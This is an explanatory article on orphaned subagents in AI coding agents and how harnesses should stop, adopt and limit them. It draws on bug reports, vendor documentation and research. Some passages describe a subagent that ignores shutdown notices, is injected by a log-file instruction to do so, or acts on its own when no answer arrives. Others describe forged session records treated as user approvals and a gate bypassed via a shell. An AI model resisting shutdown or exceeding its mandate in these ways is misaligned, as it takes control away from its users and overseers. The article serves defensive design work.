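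An old process can also prevent a new one from working. According to *Reload Window does not terminate extension child processes (Claude Code hangs)*, reloading Cursor's window left the previous `claude` process running. The user found up to three leftover processes, which together held about 3.3 GB of memory. The new Claude Code panel couldn't set up its connection and hung without showing an input box.

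### Why no hangup signal reached Factory's workers

The most damaging case in these user reports involved processes whose parent was still alive. Droid, a coding agent from the company Factory, can divide a large job among many workers. In issue 859 on Factory's tracker, *Mission/subagent worker processes become orphaned at 100% CPU when TUI session dies*, harshav167 counted 63 workers still running after a force-quit of the terminal. The workers used up the 64 GB of memory on a Mac Studio and crashed the machine.

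The terminal interface that the user sees doesn't start the workers. It connects to a separate daemon, `factoryd`, which starts each worker as its own child and exchanges data with it through pipes. When the terminal closed, this happened:

1. The terminal interface died, and its connection to the daemon dropped.
2. The workers got no hangup signal. They weren't in the interface's process group, and the daemon that had started them was a separate program that didn't depend on the terminal.
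3. The kernel didn't reparent the workers, because their parent hadn't died. A signal on the parent's death would not have helped for the same reason.
4. The daemon detected the lost connection but did nothing about the workers.

The daemon already had a method for stopping a worker, which sent SIGTERM and then SIGKILL five seconds later. harshav167 found that the method worked, but that nothing called it when the connection dropped. The daemon also ran an "orphan cleanup" every 30 minutes, which closed abandoned terminals but not the workers.

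Droid's workers were orphaned subagents, because the session that had given them their work was gone and they could still call the model and run tools. They weren't orphans in the Unix sense, so a search for processes with a new parent would have found none of them. Only the daemon had a record of which worker belonged to which session, so the fix has to be made there. harshav167 suggests that the daemon stop a session's workers when the session's connection drops, with a sweep every minute as a backup.

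harshav167's explanation for the heavy processor use is less convincing. It holds that the workers were stuck in a loop, trying to write to pipes that broke when the interface died. But those pipes led to the daemon, which was still running. The workers may simply have been continuing with their tasks. The issue's title also puts each worker at 100% of a core, while the process listing in the text gives 15 to 40%.

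### Tool servers that outlast their subagent

Codex has leaked processes in a similar way, but the leftovers are tool servers. A tool server is a separate program that gives an agent extra abilities, such as controlling a browser, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem*, Vaughan (2026) traces the leak through Codex's code. Each subagent gets its own session, which starts a new set of tool servers. When the subagent finishes, Codex ends the session's shell processes but not its tool servers. With three tool servers configured, ten finished subagents would leave 30 processes running. The fix Vaughan covers adds a shutdown method to the part of Codex that manages these servers.

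Vaughan calls the leftover servers orphans that PID 1 has adopted, but that can't be true of all of them. A Codex subagent is a thread in a larger program that keeps running when the subagent ends, so a server that Codex started directly remains a child of Codex until Codex exits. PID 1 would adopt it earlier only if Codex had started it through a helper, such as `npm exec`, and the helper had then exited.

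In *Codex Subagents spawn tons of MCP instances*, a user reports finding several leftover tool servers after starting to use subagents. Killing them produced an error in the Codex instance that was still running, so at least one of the supposed orphans was still connected to a live program. The user also suggested a prompt telling agents to remove leftover servers after each run, but an agent that followed it could easily kill a server that another agent was using.

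Cursor had a related problem with its background workers in July 2026. A user reported in *Private Workers accumulate without cleanup, leaking MCP server processes* that the workers had taken more than 10 GB of memory. Cursor confirmed the bug. A worker could hang after receiving a request to shut down, and its tool servers kept running too. The worker's log recorded the shutdown signal but no exit. Any shutdown that relies on a request has this weakness, because the process that receives the request must also finish carrying it out.

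### 4,901 zombies

True zombies are rarer in the reports, but one user found enough of them to make a computer unusable. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the problem in the ChatGPT app for Mac, which runs Codex as a subprocess. The app had 4,913 child processes, 4,901 of them zombies.

macOS allowed this user 5,333 processes, and 5,331 existed. Once the last places were taken, every `fork` in the user's session failed, so terminals, editors and build tools could no longer start anything. The roughly 120 zombies in Vellum's container had done no such harm.

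The post attributes most of the zombies to Codex workers. That is plausible, but `ps` lists a zombie only as `<defunct>`, so the user's snapshot doesn't show which programs they had been running.

Killing the ChatGPT app solved the problem because launchd, the macOS version of init, adopted the zombies and reaped them. The user could still run `kill` from an open terminal because it is built into the shell and needs no new process. However, 12 of the app's children were still running, and any that didn't exit by themselves would have become orphans.

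### How OpenClaw identifies an orphan before killing it

Several of the workarounds above rely on `pkill` and a program's name, which can hit the wrong process. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, is more careful. Its long-running main program, called the Gateway, starts Codex processes as children. If the Gateway stops without cleaning up, those processes stay behind, and the next Gateway isn't their parent. OpenClaw's *Codex process recovery* describes what happens then on Linux and macOS:

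1. Whenever the Gateway starts a Codex process, it first saves the identities of both processes in a database. Codex can't begin work until the record is safely stored, so a crash can't leave a working process that OpenClaw has no record of.
2. Before starting another Codex process, OpenClaw searches the database for any whose original Gateway is no longer running.
3. It compares the process's PID, start time and process group with the saved values. If it also saved a fingerprint of the command line, that has to match too.
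4. If everything matches, it ends the process and any descendants it can find.
5. If it can't confirm that the old process is gone, it refuses to start a new one.

The start time guards against PID reuse. Linux measures start times from when the machine booted, so OpenClaw also saves an ID for that boot. Without it, a process started after a reboot could match an old record. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the command line. OpenClaw never saves the command line itself, which could contain a password.

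By refusing to start a new process, OpenClaw prevents the "evil twin" problem that restarted supervisors can cause. But a single process it can't inspect may keep the user from working until someone deals with that process.

OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges the remaining gaps. Between the last check and the signal, the process could end and another program could receive its PID. On Linux, OpenClaw could close this gap by opening a pidfd before checking the process and then sending the signal through it. OpenClaw also misses descendants that already had a new parent when it looked. For instance, if an agent started a development server through a shell that has since exited, the process table no longer links the server to Codex. The cleanup skips processes from older versions of OpenClaw because they have no record, and it has no Windows equivalent yet.

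### Claude Code's repairs in 2026

PID reuse also caused a bug in Claude Code, which runs background agents under its own daemon. The daemon keeps a lock file containing its PID, which normally prevents a second daemon from starting. If a crash left the file behind and the operating system gave the PID to another program, background agents never started again, presumably because Claude Code mistook that program for its daemon. Anthropic fixed the bug in July.

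The same release also fixed a bug in the orphan cleanup. Claude Code keeps its list of background agents in a file, which a crash can damage. Before the fix, even brief corruption of that list could disable the cleanup permanently.

Other fixes dealt with processes that outlived the daemon or the editor. *Compare Versions*, a page that compares Claude Code releases, lists a fix for macOS helper processes that used 100% of a processor core after the daemon exited. In October, Anthropic extended a notice in its extension for the VS Code editor to cover a Claude process left running after the extension restarts. The leftover process usually exits on its own within about ten minutes, but until then two processes may be attached to one conversation.

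Some of these problems lasted into December. According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 2.1.335 fixed a bug on Windows that left most background tasks, such as development servers, running after the user closed their chat in VS Code. It also fixed `claude stop`, which stops a background session but sometimes exited without doing anything or showing a message if the user ran it just after the daemon had died.

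## How should a subagent be stopped when its orchestrator is gone?

A subagent that has lost its orchestrator should get a notice and some time to clean up, and then be terminated. The harness or a supervisor has to terminate it, because the model may keep working after it gets the notice. Even then, work that the subagent has already handed to a remote service may continue.

### Three subagents and three rules

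Suppose orchestrator 4200 has started three subagents as separate processes on the user's machine, and then it crashes.

- Subagent A (process 4210) is running a project's tests.
- Subagent B (process 4211) has found two ways to change a database and is waiting for the orchestrator to choose one.
- Subagent C (process 4212) is installing a new version of a website on six servers, one at a time. Three are done and the fourth is under way.

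An ordinary parent's death sends no signal to its children, so the three subagents normally aren't notified. On Linux, the launcher could set SIGHUP as each subagent's parent-death signal. When the parent dies, SIGHUP then kills the subagent's harness unless the harness catches it.

| | No notice | SIGHUP, default action | SIGHUP caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, testing | Finishes the tests, then may start fixing what failed | Dies, but the tests may keep running | Stops the tests, saves their output and exits |
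| B, waiting | May wait forever | Dies, and its question may be lost | Saves its question and findings, then exits |
| C, deploying | Updates all six servers | Dies with three servers updated and the fourth in an unknown state | Finishes or undoes the fourth server, records where it stopped and exits |

If the subagents get no notice, C may do exactly what the user wants, provided the crash was an accident. But if the user killed the orchestrator because the new version was broken, C installs the broken version everywhere. A does little harm until the tests end and it chooses its next step. B achieves nothing and keeps its memory and any locks it holds.

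Sudden death suits A and B better than C, even if it leaves A's tests running.

Catching the signal gives the best result for all three if there is enough time. Suppose C needs 40 seconds for each server. processx waits 5 seconds before it sends SIGKILL, and Claude Code gives background commands 1.5 seconds when the user exits. Either limit could cut C off partway through the fourth server, which is no better than the default action. The orchestrator should therefore set a grace period for each task when it assigns it, based on what an interruption would damage.

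A Unix program can also block most signals, and the kernel holds a blocked signal until the program unblocks it. C's harness could block SIGHUP while it updates one server and accept it before starting the next. Li and colleagues found no counterpart in agents for signals or for blocking them.

### The blocked subagent

B is like a stopped job in an orphaned process group. In the earlier terminal session, `tar` was suspended and the shell could no longer resume it. B is waiting for an answer that only the orchestrator could give, so like `tar`, it can't resume by itself.

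B's harness is asleep, waiting for a message, and hasn't been stopped by a signal, so the kernel's rule for stopped jobs doesn't apply. Something else has to do for B what the kernel does for `tar`.

The kernel sends SIGHUP to notify the job of what has happened, then SIGCONT to wake it. The harness must likewise both notify B and end its wait, for instance by returning an error in place of the answer. If the harness only adds a notice to B's conversation, nothing happens, because it won't call the model again until the answer arrives.

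Waking B without telling it why could be worse than leaving it asleep, because B would see that no answer had come and might take the silence as permission to choose for itself. The notice should therefore arrive before or with the wake-up.

Claude Code has parts of such a mechanism. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that denies tool calls that would otherwise wait for someone's permission. The agent then continues its turn, even if it is a subagent. It gets a clear refusal but doesn't learn whether its orchestrator is still there.

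According to Anthropic's documentation, if a Claude Code background session has asked the user a question and nobody has attached to it for about an hour, the supervisor stops its process but keeps the conversation on disk. The session resumes when someone replies. If the session is waiting on a permission prompt instead, its process keeps running.

Saving B's conversation is better than anything the kernel can do for `tar`, which must either stay suspended or risk being killed. The saved conversation, including B's question, could stay on disk for days using almost no resources.

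Unix sends the hangup to every process in the orphaned group if even one of them is stopped. This part of the rule would work badly for subagents, because B's unanswered question would interrupt C's deployment. A harness should decide what to do with each subagent separately.

### Should the harness or the model handle the notice?

Li and colleagues write that an agent "can be killed but not asked to stop". They propose that the harness deliver and enforce a stop signal with a grace period. The harness would also check that the task and all its descendants had ended, which would have caught the false success they found in Claude Code's `TaskStop`.

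They want enforcement outside the model because, in current agents, the model handles what happens after an interruption, and something in its context could lead it to ignore the interruption. They based this part of their work on an analysis of designs and documentation, not on an experiment.

Their claim that nobody can ask an agent to stop is too broad. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which a lead agent can ask a teammate to shut down. The teammate can exit, or refuse and explain why. The user can also select a teammate in the lead's terminal and press `x` to stop it. But both methods depend on the lead's session, so neither works after that session crashes.

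A Unix program can refuse too, by ignoring SIGTERM, but its author wrote that response in advance, and an administrator can learn what it is. A model takes in a shutdown notice as more text alongside its instructions, and its response can vary. C's model might reasonably decide that leaving three servers on the old version is worse than disobeying. It might also find an instruction in a log file to disregard shutdown notices.

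The notice may also arrive late, because a model reads nothing while it waits for a command to finish. In November, Anthropic made messages reach a busy background agent sooner by moving its running command to the background without stopping it. If A exited in response to such a message, its tests would keep running, and the harness would have to stop them separately.

A command that the harness carries out itself avoids both problems. In Claude Code's list of background sessions, a user can reply to a session with `/stop`. Claude Code then ends the session at once without passing the text to the model. The drawback is that the model has no chance to clean up.

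The harness should therefore track the deadline, refuse new work and force the subagent to stop when time runs out. It can stop A's tests and save B's conversation with fixed code, because neither job needs judgment. C's model may need to see the notice, because deciding whether to finish or undo the work on the fourth server does need judgment. During the grace period, the harness could limit C to the tools it needs to do either.

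Claude Code can already run fixed code of this kind through hooks, which are commands that users attach to events such as the end of a tool call. Since November, the hooks for a finished tool call run even if a new message has interrupted the turn, and they have up to 10 seconds to finish.

### Work that continues after a local stop

C may have asked a deployment service to update the fourth server. Killing C closes its connection, but the service may already have accepted the request and may complete it anyway. Programs that use a network have always had this problem, and no Unix signal solves it.

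The protocols that agents use don't guarantee a stop either. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancellation is only a request in both MCP and A2A, a protocol through which agents on different systems exchange work. A service can acknowledge the request while the work continues or a message it has already sent is still on its way. The problem may become more common. In November, Claude Code's terminal version began supporting MCP tasks, which let a tool server run a long job in the background while the agent does something else.

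Work can continue after a cancellation even when everything runs inside one process. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks by cancelling a run while one of its tools was busy. The tests used no model, and each tool wrote to a log at the point where a real action, such as sending an email, would become irreversible. A framework failed if the log entry appeared after the program had been told that the run was cancelled.

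All six frameworks failed in at least one configuration. In the five Python frameworks, the late action came from a tool running on a separate thread. When the run was cancelled, the framework stopped waiting for the thread, but the thread kept running. In three of the five, the same tool cancelled cleanly when Khan wrote it as asynchronous code, which regularly hands control back to the framework. The JavaScript framework failed even with asynchronous code. Whether a stop works can therefore depend on how the tool is written, which the user can't see.

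Khan's tests show that late actions can happen but don't measure how often. The tests also cover only the case where the process is still alive. If the process dies, its threads die too, and only work handed to other processes or machines can continue.

Khan ran the same test on Temporal, a system that records the steps of long-running programs so that they can resume after a failure. Temporal delivers cancellations to a tool through heartbeats, regular messages the tool can send to show that it is still working. A tool that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing further, while an otherwise identical tool that sent none completed its action after the cancellation. Likewise, a subagent can be stopped partway through its work if it checks in regularly, but if it works for an hour without checking in, it will receive the cancellation only at the end.

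What a framework's stop command covers also varies, according to a comparison in *Airlock* (2026):

| Framework | How to stop a run | What happens to work under way |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | A cancellation token, a stop condition or stopping the runtime | It cancels asynchronous tools and kills code executors; other tools and the current message finish |
| CrewAI | No stop command, only limits on time and iterations | Checks and human review come only after a task has run |
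| OpenAI Agents SDK | Cancelling at once or after the current turn | Asynchronous tools stop at the next point where they yield control; other tools continue |
| Semantic Kernel | An experimental cancel command, or stopping the runtime | Agents that have already received a message continue |

### An idle process that costs money

An idle orphaned Unix process normally uses few resources. An orphaned subagent may look just as idle in `ps` while a provider's servers work on its next reply at the user's expense. Killing the harness prevents further requests, but the user may still pay for the one in progress.

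An idle subagent can also have more work to do later. In Claude Code, a background session may be waiting for the next round of a `/loop`, a command that repeats a task. The supervisor treats such a session as working and keeps its process alive.

Li and colleagues list managing tokens among the problems that operating systems never had to solve, because a token is both a computing resource and a monetary cost. They found that agents have no token budget and no watchdog, a separate program to detect an agent stuck in a loop. A cleanup tool that looks for busy processors would miss an orphaned agent in this state, so it should count requests to the model instead. A spending limit at the provider would still work if the user's machine were unreachable.

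### Cancelling a whole tree

Subagents can start subagents of their own and pass work to remote services, so stopping the three processes may not stop all the work. Killing everything that descends from the orchestrator can also stop work that other jobs need. Zhu and Wang give the example of a remote worker that serves two separate jobs. Cancelling one job shouldn't kill the worker, but the worker should stop using the permissions it got from that job.

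Their design withdraws one job's permissions instead of killing a tree of processes:

1. A central record marks the job's current permissions as retired, so no part of the system can issue new ones under them.
2. Each service that can act on the job's behalf sets up a fence, a check immediately before the action that rejects anything relying on the retired permissions.
3. Each service accounts for whatever might still carry those permissions, such as tasks, credentials, queued messages and timers. It closes each one, records that the action went through before the fence, or moves it to another job that independently authorizes it.
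4. A coordinator matches the messages that services sent one another with those they received. Otherwise two services could each report that they had nothing left to do while a message was on its way between them.
5. The result is "quiescent" (nothing can still act under the old permissions), "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The third result, "indeterminate", prevents the kind of false report that `TaskStop` gave. The design returns it when a service doesn't answer, and a timeout never changes it to success.

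In Zhu and Wang's tests, late actions got through when the system only cancelled the job, or retired its permissions without fences. When the system retired the permissions and used fences, the fences rejected late actions. But the tests involved no real providers, and every relevant service would have to cooperate. The design also doesn't undo anything, so a server that C has already updated stays updated.

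Khan proposes a simpler fence called SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every action with an outside effect. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate refuses that run's later actions. It blocked the late actions in all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. SoundGate works only if every action goes through it. An agent with a shell can bypass it in many ways, and Khan's protection for network traffic doesn't cover shared files.

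Cancelling one subagent can also start others. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager agent can cancel a subtask, which kills its process and puts "[CANCELLED]" in place of its result. Subtasks that were waiting for that result then proceed as though they had it. If a fourth subagent were due to announce the new website after C finished, cancelling only C under this rule would cause the announcement to go out. Whoever cancels a task has to deal with the tasks waiting for it at the same time.

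### Die by default, or survive by default?

The best argument for letting an orphaned subagent continue is that its orchestrator's crash is no evidence about whether the user still wants the work. C's deployment may matter more than the orchestrator that requested it. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* instructs its manager agent to let a subtask finish unless there is strong evidence that it can't be saved, because cancelling wastes the time already spent and an unfinished subtask adds nothing to the final answer. Unix also usually lets orphaned processes continue, and Debian and Fedora kept that rule when systemd tried to end leftover processes at logout.

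The best argument for killing an orphaned subagent is that it keeps choosing new actions and spending money with nobody to correct it. Killing an agent also loses less than killing most processes, because a harness can save the conversation and resume it later.

Li and colleagues warn that a resumed agent may repeat an interrupted action, such as sending an email. In both versions of LangGraph, Khan observed that an action taken before a pause for approval ran again afterward. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat it. A and B can therefore stop and resume fairly safely, but C needs a reliable record of which servers it has updated.

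Claude Code uses both defaults. If the supervisor dies on macOS or Linux, its sessions stop unless a new supervisor connects within about a minute, though their conversations stay on disk. If only one session's process stops, the background subagents it started carry over to its next process unless the user has turned this off. In November, Anthropic changed the default for loops that set their own schedule, so that a loop now ends if the agent finishes a turn without scheduling the next one. Previously, Claude Code scheduled a fallback.

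The one-minute rule works like a lease, a permission that expires unless someone renews it. It tolerates a brief crash but still limits how long an orphan can run. A subagent's credentials can expire the same way, which would also limit subagents on other machines. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) includes an expiry time in every delegation from one agent to another, though it describes a draft architecture without test results.

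For most subagents, the better default is a lease that, when it expires, gives the subagent notice and then terminates it. Stopping A or B by mistake means repeating some work, but leaving them running by mistake can cost money and cause unwanted changes. A task like C's needs an exception, which the orchestrator should declare before the task starts, with a limit on time and spending. After a crash, the exception could let C update all six servers. If the user pressed stop, it should only let C bring the fourth server to a safe state.

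## Who should take over an orphaned subagent, and with what authority?

A supervisor program should take custody of an orphaned subagent, and the person who wanted the work should decide what it may do next. The supervisor can keep the agent's process and conversation safe, but the agent may also need someone to answer its questions, approve its actions and judge its results, which the supervisor can't do. Unix doesn't need this split because init only has to collect an exit status.

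### What an adopter has to do

Init can adopt any process because it doesn't need to know anything about the process. The three subagents from the earlier example need an adopter that knows more. When A's tests end, someone has to decide whether the failures are worth fixing. B is waiting to hear which of two database changes to make. C may need permission to restart a server, and afterward someone has to check that the website works.

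An adopter may lack information that existed only in the orchestrator's conversation. Suppose the user told orchestrator 4200 that the database must stay online, but the orchestrator left this out of B's instructions because it expected to make the choice itself. An adopter that reads only B's conversation could pick the change that takes the database down. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how context may shrink, agents may misread permissions, and responsibility may become harder to trace as a task passes from a user to a supervising agent and on to subagents.

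Even a well-informed adopter needs authority to answer the subagent's questions. For example, correctly guessing which database change the user would prefer doesn't entitle a program to order that change.

It therefore helps to separate custody from direction. Custody means keeping the subagent's process or saved conversation, enforcing limits, and stopping the subagent if necessary. Direction means telling it what to do. A program that doesn't understand the task can take custody, much as init does with orphaned processes, but direction requires knowledge of the task and authority.

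### Four candidates

| Candidate | What it knows | What it can do for B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor program | Which session is which, and little else | Save B's question and show it to the user | Can't choose between the two changes |
| Nearest surviving ancestor agent | The larger task that the orchestrator's work belonged to | Answer, if the larger task settles the question | Often doesn't exist |
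| Restarted orchestrator | Whatever it saved before the crash | Answer as it would have done before | Its saved record may be incomplete or altered |
| User | What they want | Answer with full authority | May be away, or unfamiliar with the details |

An ancestor agent would adopt orphaned subagents as a Linux subreaper adopts orphaned processes, but it has a better claim to them than a subreaper does. If a main agent had asked 4200 to release a new version of the website and 4200 crashed, the main agent would still know what the release was for and could probably tell B whether the database may go offline. Claude Code's non-interactive mode already sends a stranded subagent's report to the main conversation. But reading three unfamiliar conversations would use up much of the main agent's context. And if the user started 4200 from a shell, its nearest surviving ancestor is Bash, which is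 not an agent and can't take over the work.

A restarted orchestrator is the best informed of the programs if its conversation survived, but the saved conversation may not be trustworthy. Li and colleagues added a forged record to saved sessions in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, then resumed them. Each tool loaded the record as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. Forging a record requires write access to the session file, which the agent itself may have. An orchestrator restored from such a file could wrongly treat B's riskier option as approved by the user.

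B also has to know that a message really comes from its new orchestrator. Li and colleagues tested this in the other direction by having a subagent put a false sender label in its report. In Codex CLI, nothing distinguished the false label from a genuine one, but Claude Code rewrote it and Gemini CLI wrapped the report so that the label couldn't pass as real. A message announcing an adoption would need at least that much protection, so the harness should record the change of parent so that B doesn't have to rely on the message's text.

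The user is the only candidate whose authority isn't delegated by someone else. But a user who returns to 20 stranded subagents may not understand many of their questions. Claude Code's agent view can make this worse because it lists background sessions without giving their subagents separate rows, so the user would have to open a session to find a stranded subagent.

### Sessions that have an owner from the start

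Two existing designs avoid the need for adoption in many cases by giving each session a long-lived owner when it starts.

In Claude Code, a session that a user starts by typing `claude` belongs to its terminal and ends when the terminal closes. A background session is a separate process under a supervisor, which Claude Code launches the first time the user needs it. Anthropic documents what the supervisor does with these processes:

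- If a session's process exits unexpectedly, the supervisor restarts it.
- If the user moved a session to the background and then ended it with `kill`, Claude Code marks it as stopped and leaves it that way.
- After a software update, the supervisor restarts itself on the new version and moves idle sessions over, without interrupting those that are working or waiting for the user.
- If memory runs low, it stops idle sessions.

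All of this concerns custody, and a session that reaches a permission prompt still waits for a person to answer it. A reply typed into the overview doesn't count as approval, because Claude Code queues it until the user opens the session and answers the prompt there. Claude Code also refuses to open a stopped session if another process already has its conversation open, which prevents two copies from working on it at once.

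When a session's process restarts, its subagents normally carry over, but shell commands the subagents started do not. If a subagent carried over but isn't running, a notice in the conversation identifies it. The main agent responds to the notice without waiting for the user, so it has a chance to decide whether the work still matters, which init doesn't give a Unix parent.

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an open-source harness that extends this kind of ownership to every subagent. A daemon owns the sessions, and the user's window is only a client that can disconnect. This suits very long jobs, such as one Prime Agent run that lasted 85.5 hours, because the user doesn't have to keep a terminal open.

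A session in Prime Agent is "running" while it takes a turn or uses a tool, "idle" when it is loaded but has nothing to do, and "inactive" when the daemon has unloaded it but can recover it from disk. Main agents and subagents go through the same states, and each session keeps its ID and the record of its parent throughout. Prime Agent restores an orphan's original parent under the same ID, whereas Unix would assign the orphan a new parent.

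Messages between agents go through queues that the daemon manages. If B asked its question while its parent was inactive, the question would stay in the queue until the parent became active again. The parent's handle for B, the reference it received when it created B, would still work after a restart. External programs don't survive a restart, and neither do Python objects that the harness can't save to disk. The harness has to recreate them from stored files or outside services.

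Under either design, closing a window doesn't orphan a session, because the window never owned it. But having an owner doesn't ensure that a subagent's question gets answered. If nobody reactivates B's parent, B's question will presumably stay in the queue. An owner also needs a rule for what to do when the client disappears. Factory's daemon owned its workers but left 63 of them running after the user's terminal died.

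### Who may terminate a subagent?

On Unix, permission to end a process depends on user IDs. An ordinary process may signal another if its real or effective user ID matches the target's real or saved user ID. The real ID is normally that of the person who started the process, and the effective ID is the one the kernel uses for most permission checks. Parentage doesn't matter, so subagent A could kill C, as could the user's text editor.

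Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, define a much narrower default for agents:

Terminate(*a*, *b*) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(*a*) ∧ ((*a*, *b*) ∈ *E* ∨ *a* = *a*₀)

Here κ(*a*) is agent *a*'s set of capabilities, *E* is the set of parent-child pairs, and *a*₀ is the main agent at the top of the tree. Agent *a* may terminate agent *b* only if *a* has the "kill" capability and is either *b*'s direct parent or the main agent. Under this rule, A couldn't terminate C.

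The sentence that explains the formula is broader, because it lets the direct parent and the main agent terminate "any of their descendants", which would include a parent's grandchildren. Suppose a main agent started 4200, 4200 started C, and C started a helper to watch the servers. If C crashes, 4200 may terminate the helper under the broader wording but not under the formula. The main agent may do so under both.

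If the main agent crashes, its direct children have no surviving agent above them, and neither version of the rule lets any other agent stop them. A, B and C are in this position when 4200 is the main agent. The user can still stop them, since the rule covers only agents, but may be asleep.

Cai and colleagues allow explicit authorization to override the default, so a harness could authorize the supervisor in advance to terminate any subagent. This is safer than letting the supervisor approve actions, because a mistaken termination usually means repeating some work, while a mistaken approval might delete a database.

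Unlike the kernel, a harness can also pass control to a successor its developers choose. In OpenAI's multi-agent sessions, the harness supplies the tools for creating, messaging, waiting for and interrupting subagents. Its developers could give the successor the same tools for the subagents already running.

The programs that subagents start also need an owner. Nous Research's Hermes Agent assigns each background process to the agent that started it. When the harness closes a subagent, it ends that subagent's remaining processes, including those from earlier turns, and leaves those of its parent and siblings running. This works even when agents share a terminal, whereas a Unix cleanup tool that had only the terminal to go by could not tell one agent's processes from another's.

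### A user ID is not a mandate

The Unix analogy is weakest on authority. An orphaned process keeps its user ID and the permissions that go with it, and a program like `sort` needs no other authority.

Subagents start out in a similar position. Li and colleagues tested whether a subagent could write outside its assigned folder, using Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in three permission modes each. In all 45 runs, five for each combination of tool and mode, the subagent could do so exactly when its parent could. Subagents in OpenAI's multi-agent feature share the tools available to the request that started them. Li and colleagues did not test what happens after an orchestrator dies.

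Inherited permissions show what a subagent can do. Its mandate, meaning what somebody wants it to do, came from a person through the orchestrator. C may hold a password for all six servers, and has the same user ID, whether the user still wants the new website or has just cancelled it.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) separates three kinds of delegation that a user ID doesn't distinguish. Full delegation lets an agent do anything its delegator could. Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, such as the six web servers. Conditional delegation applies only while certain conditions hold, such as the agent being on a company's network. Another condition could be that the orchestrator is still running. The framework evaluates chains of delegation while the agents run, so a condition can fail partway through a task.

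Restarting an agent can also unintentionally change its permissions. Li and colleagues found that resuming a session restored its content and schedules but not its permission mode. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's supervisor does keep the permission mode when it restarts a background session. Depending on how it is restarted after a crash, an orchestrator may therefore have more or fewer permissions than before, while its subagents still have the ones they started with.

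### Does authority survive the orchestrator?

The approach closest to Unix fixes a subagent's authority when it starts. C received the job of updating six servers, and the user's request doesn't change when the program that passed it on dies. This works even if nobody can be reached. It also limits what the subagent may do, provided the original grant was narrow. Sharma and Shah require that a subagent's scope never exceed its parent's, and that a record of who delegated to whom travel with the work.

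OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, contains a version of such a grant. An agent must work within an agreed scope, which could be a record listing the allowed tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Subagents must work under the same scope as the agent that delegated to them.

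A fixed grant doesn't account for later changes in circumstances. C's original scope would still cover all six servers even after the user had found that the new website was broken. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fresh authorization check at every privileged action, especially after a delay or handoff. It also recommends passing an interruption down to subagents, which can otherwise keep running ungoverned after their supervisor agent has been terminated.

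The opposite view is that a subagent's authority lapses with its delegator. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which agents act under digital credentials, and each subagent's credential derives from its orchestrator's. Revoking the orchestrator's credential invalidates its subagents' credentials too, so nobody has to find and instruct each subagent.

The proposal considers an objection from agency law, the law on people who act for others. Revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but a third party may still be able to rely on its "ostensible" authority, which it appears to have because of how the principal presented it. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he was still bound to a trader who had dealt with the agent before and didn't know of the change. By analogy, a hosting company that had accepted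 C's first three updates might hold the user to the fourth. The proposal reduces this risk by having each counterparty's system check the credential and refuse a revoked one, but this helps only with counterparties that have installed the check.

In practice, a crash doesn't revoke anything by itself. Someone has to notice the crash and revoke the credential, or the credential has to expire. C then loses the authority to repair the fourth server along with the authority to update the fifth, so immediate revocation could leave the website in a worse state than either finishing or undoing the update.

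Revocation can also remove too much authority when a subagent has more than one source of it. Zhu and Wang cite a system called VERA that withdraws permissions along one chain of delegation but preserves any that the agent still holds through another valid chain. For a subagent shared by two jobs, this is better than ending all its authority when either orchestrator dies.

The remaining view is that when the orchestrator is gone, authority returns to the human it was acting for, because it never had authority of its own. The Model Spec partly supports this. Under the spec, only the original user or developer can approve a change to the agreed scope, even if an action outside it would seem to be in the user's interest. The spec also gives messages from assistants and tools no authority by default, so an AI agent that adopts a subagent would need either a higher instruction that grants it authority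 or an application that delivers its instructions as a user's or developer's. OpenAI updated the spec in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention subagents.

The Model Spec makes the delegating agent responsible for ensuring that its subagents obey later changes, including requests to stop, but it doesn't cover subagents orphaned when that agent crashes. A crashed orchestrator can't do this, so the harness or supervisor has to.

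In the version of Anthropic's constitution published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should act and why, an orchestrator counts as the operator or user of its subagents, and what they send back counts as information rather than instructions. These roles depend on a party's position in the conversation, not on whether it is a human or an AI. An adopter that the harness puts in the orchestrator's place would therefore acquire the orchestrator's standing with B, so it matters who can be put there. The constitution does limit what an adopter can pass on, because authority to approve can't grow as it passes down the chain. If an agent that lacks the authority to approve something relays an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved it, not as the approval itself.

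Returning every decision to the human is a problem when the human is away. C can't leave the fourth server half updated until morning. Even people who are present may not decide well. The Model Spec warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can train them to approve everything, and someone facing 20 orphans at once would be tempted to do the same.

### Keeping the limit but narrowing the permission

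*Agent-ZTA* (2026) helps to combine these views by distinguishing the authority delegated to an agent from the authority it can use at a given moment, which may be less but not more. A problem with an agent further up the chain could reduce a subagent's usable authority even if the subagent's own credential is still valid.

The permissions originally granted to a subagent would remain the maximum under any adopter. When the orchestrator dies, the supervisor would take custody, and the subagent would keep only the permissions it needs to reach a safe stopping point. The user could restore the rest, or authorize an agent in advance to do so.

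A could then finish its tests and save the output, but it couldn't start editing code. B's question would go to the user, or to a surviving ancestor if the user had already authorized that agent to answer such questions. C could bring the fourth server to a safe state, and go further only under an exception declared in advance. A restarted orchestrator could resume directing all three once the harness had confirmed its identity, unless the user had deliberately stopped it.

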